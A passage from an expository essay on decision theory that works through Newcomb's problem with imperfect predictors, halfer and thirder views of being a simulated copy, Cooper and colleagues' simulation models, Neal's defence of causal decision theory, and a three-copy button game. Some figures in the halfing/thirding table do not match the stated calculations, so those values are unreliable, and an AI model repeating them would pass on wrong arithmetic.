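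A predictor who is right 75% of the time is harder to analyze. Before the game, a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 on average, and a policy of two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as someone who tosses a coin. On heads, she fills box B at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills box B only if the copy one-boxes. She therefore predicts correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%.

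An agent facing the choice has to decide how likely it is to be the copy. On the view called halfing, the agent learns nothing from the fact that it is choosing, so tails keeps a probability of 1/2. The agent assigns half of that to being the copy, which gives a probability of 1/4. On the view called thirding, the agent gives equal weight to the three positions it could be in: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the copy after tails. Its probability of being the copy is then 1/3.

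| View | Probability of being the copy | Average gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | about $332,667 |

Thirders and halfers both favour one-boxing here, but they can disagree when the predictor is weaker. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. Evaluated before the game, a policy of one-boxing gains an expected $1,000,000 × s and costs $1,000, so it is better when s is above 0.001. A thirder assigns probability s/(1 + s) to being the copy and 1/(1 + s) to being real. This divides both the gain and the cost by 1 + s, so a thirder also one-boxes when s is above 0.001. A halfer assigns s/2 and 1 − s/2, and one-boxes only when s is above about 0.002. Piccione and Rubinstein had shown that thirding always permits the best policy when all the dependence comes from exact copies.

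Cooper and colleagues extend this to agents that are not copies. They describe the dependence with a function F. If the agent cooperates with probability p, it believes its twin cooperates with probability F(p). In one example, F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. A twin would behave this way if she simulated the agent three times, did what most of the simulations did with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. In their story, the twin takes a drug that erases her memory and chooses twice, running three simulations each time. There are then six simulated choices and one real one, so the agent assigns probability 1/7 to being the real agent.

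Many functions F do not match any fixed number of simulations, but Cooper and colleagues can approximate any continuous F with a series of simulation models. If F is discontinuous, there are problems in which no reasonable view the agent could take about where it is makes CDT always permit the best policy. Cooper and colleagues must also assume that, once the policies are fixed, each part of the environment randomizes independently of the others. Even under these conditions, they prove only that CDT permits the best policy, and CDT may permit worse ones too.

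The larger drawback is that the agent starts with F, a function that describes how another agent's behaviour varies with its own. A dependence weight was supposed to measure this same relationship. Cooper and colleagues treat F as part of the agent's beliefs and do not say where it comes from.

For selfish twins, the method also needs an odd assumption about whose payoff each twin cares about. Suppose a twin thinks she is equally likely to be making her own choice or her copy's. Defecting gains her 1 in the first case and loses her 2 in the second, so she cooperates. But this assumes she cares about the same player's payoff in both cases. If she cares about whichever player she turns out to be, defecting gains her 1 in both cases, so she defects.

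### Keeping causal decision theory as it is

Many causal decision theorists see no fault in CDT. Schwarz rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that CDT also involves impossible suppositions. He says we can imagine someone taking one box by imagining that her decision function tells her to, without holding the function fixed and making her body disobey it.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argued that Newcomb's problem looks hard only because people discuss it in the abstract. If R is the predictor's accuracy, EDT recommends one-boxing when $1,000,000 × R is greater than $1,000,000 × (1 − R) + $1,000, or R > 0.5005. EDT and CDT therefore disagree even when the predictor does only slightly better than chance. Neal describes predictors who could reach a useful accuracy today from statistical patterns in data such as a person's age or the courses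 she took. He argues that in such cases, where the participant has plenty of time to think after the boxes are closed, it is rational to take both boxes.

Neal thinks that only a predictor who simulates people's thoughts could be almost perfect. If consciousness depends only on how a mind functions, the simulated person would also be conscious and could not tell that she was simulated. CDT then recommends taking one box, for the reason Cooper and colleagues give. Neal concludes that CDT is right in both kinds of case. He regards the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting in a large election as more like the feasible cases, so under the usual assumptions about what people want, he recommends defecting and staying at home.

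Neal's feasible cases count against EDT more than against FDT. A prediction based on age or education may not depend on the output of anyone's decision function, and an FDT agent would then take both boxes too. MacAskill criticised FDT for this behaviour in his example of the Scots and the English. The theories disagree when a predictor reasons accurately about an agent without running a copy of it. Neal's argument that this cannot happen is plausible for people, the only participants in his standard problem. It doesn't apply to short programs, since an opponent can sometimes prove what a short program returns.

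CDT agents can also cooperate if their designer changes what they care about. In Schwarz's prison version of the twin case, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as her own, so that she considers their total. If her partner stays silent, the total is 2 years if she stays silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her partner confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so a CDT agent can choose it. Schwarz thinks evolution may have solved such problems this way. Changing what agents care about answers the question of how to design them, but not the original question about twins who care only about themselves.

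*Operationalizing FDT* gives a different example against CDT, in which the copies do not compete. Someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each copy can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. If all three press, it gains $997, and if none do, it gets nothing.

A copy that follows CDT treats the other two copies' choices as fixed. If it expects neither to press, pressing would lose $1 and achieve nothing. If it expects both to press, the $1,000 is already safe, and pressing would still lose $1. Its press would matter only if exactly one of the others pressed, which can't happen because the copies are identical and deterministic. So it never presses. An FDT agent sets the output of all three copies, so they all press and it gains $997. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma,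 a CDT agent has no opponent to beat here.

In the discussion of the post, one reader replied that CDT permits the best policy if the copies can randomise. The calculation is easiest with a prize of $5 instead of $1,000. Let P be the probability that each copy presses, independently of the others. The probability that at least two press is 3P² − 2P³, so the expected payoff is

5(3P² − 2P³) − 3P.

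This is highest when P(1 − P) = 0.1, which gives P ≈ 0.887 and a payoff of about $2.16, compared with $2 if all three copies pressed. At this value of P, the chance that exactly one of the other two presses is 2P(1 − P) = 0.2. Pressing therefore brings an expected 0.2 × $5 = $1, which is what it costs. Each copy is indifferent between its options, so it has no causal reason to depart from the policy. With a prize of $1,000, the same calculation gives a P of about 99.95%.

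The reply shows that the failure is narrower than it looks. Even without a randomising device, a copy should press if it thinks there is more than a one in 1,000 chance that the other two will differ. But CDT also permits never pressing, which the reader granted is the more robust of the two policies. The reply also changes the problem, because deterministic copies in identical circumstances would read the same pseudorandom digits and do the same thing. Cooper and colleagues say that the version of CDT they use works badly when an agent cannot randomise.

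### Whether there is anything to find

A more radical response is to stop looking for a correct account of counterfactuals. The word "heap" is too vague for science to discover how many grains of sand make one, and "if this had happened, that would have followed" may be vague in the same way. People may judge such claims by a mixture of experience and habit that no short definition captures, and every precise definition may go wrong somewhere. On this view, we should dissolve the question by showing why it seemed to need an answer.

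One reader of *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* made the related argument that physics contains no agents or choices, and that we use those ideas to simplify. On this view, the mathematics of a game is clear once we have listed the moves and payoffs. If we then add that one player has predicted the other, we have changed the game, and the puzzle comes from treating it as the old one. The reader concluded that there are facts about what physical systems do and about mathematical games, but no fact about which decision theory is true. Another reader asked whether this view could account for the usefulness of maximising expected utility. He was looking for mathematics to build into an AI, and he admitted that his standards for judging it were messy.

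On a milder version, there are many ways to make a supposition consistent, and the designer can choose the ones that suit her purpose. For example, to suppose that a vase did not break, we delete the facts that imply it broke and then reason as usual. The answer depends on which facts we delete.

For many purposes this is enough. Vagueness does little harm when the cases near the boundary have nearly equal payoffs, as they do when a dependence weight is close to the threshold for cooperating. But in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer's choice determines whether each copy gets 2 or 1. She also can't choose however she likes, because her program may meet one that somebody else designed. If her program treats the opponent's output as varying with its own, but the opponent defects regardless of what her program does, her program cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent gets 3.
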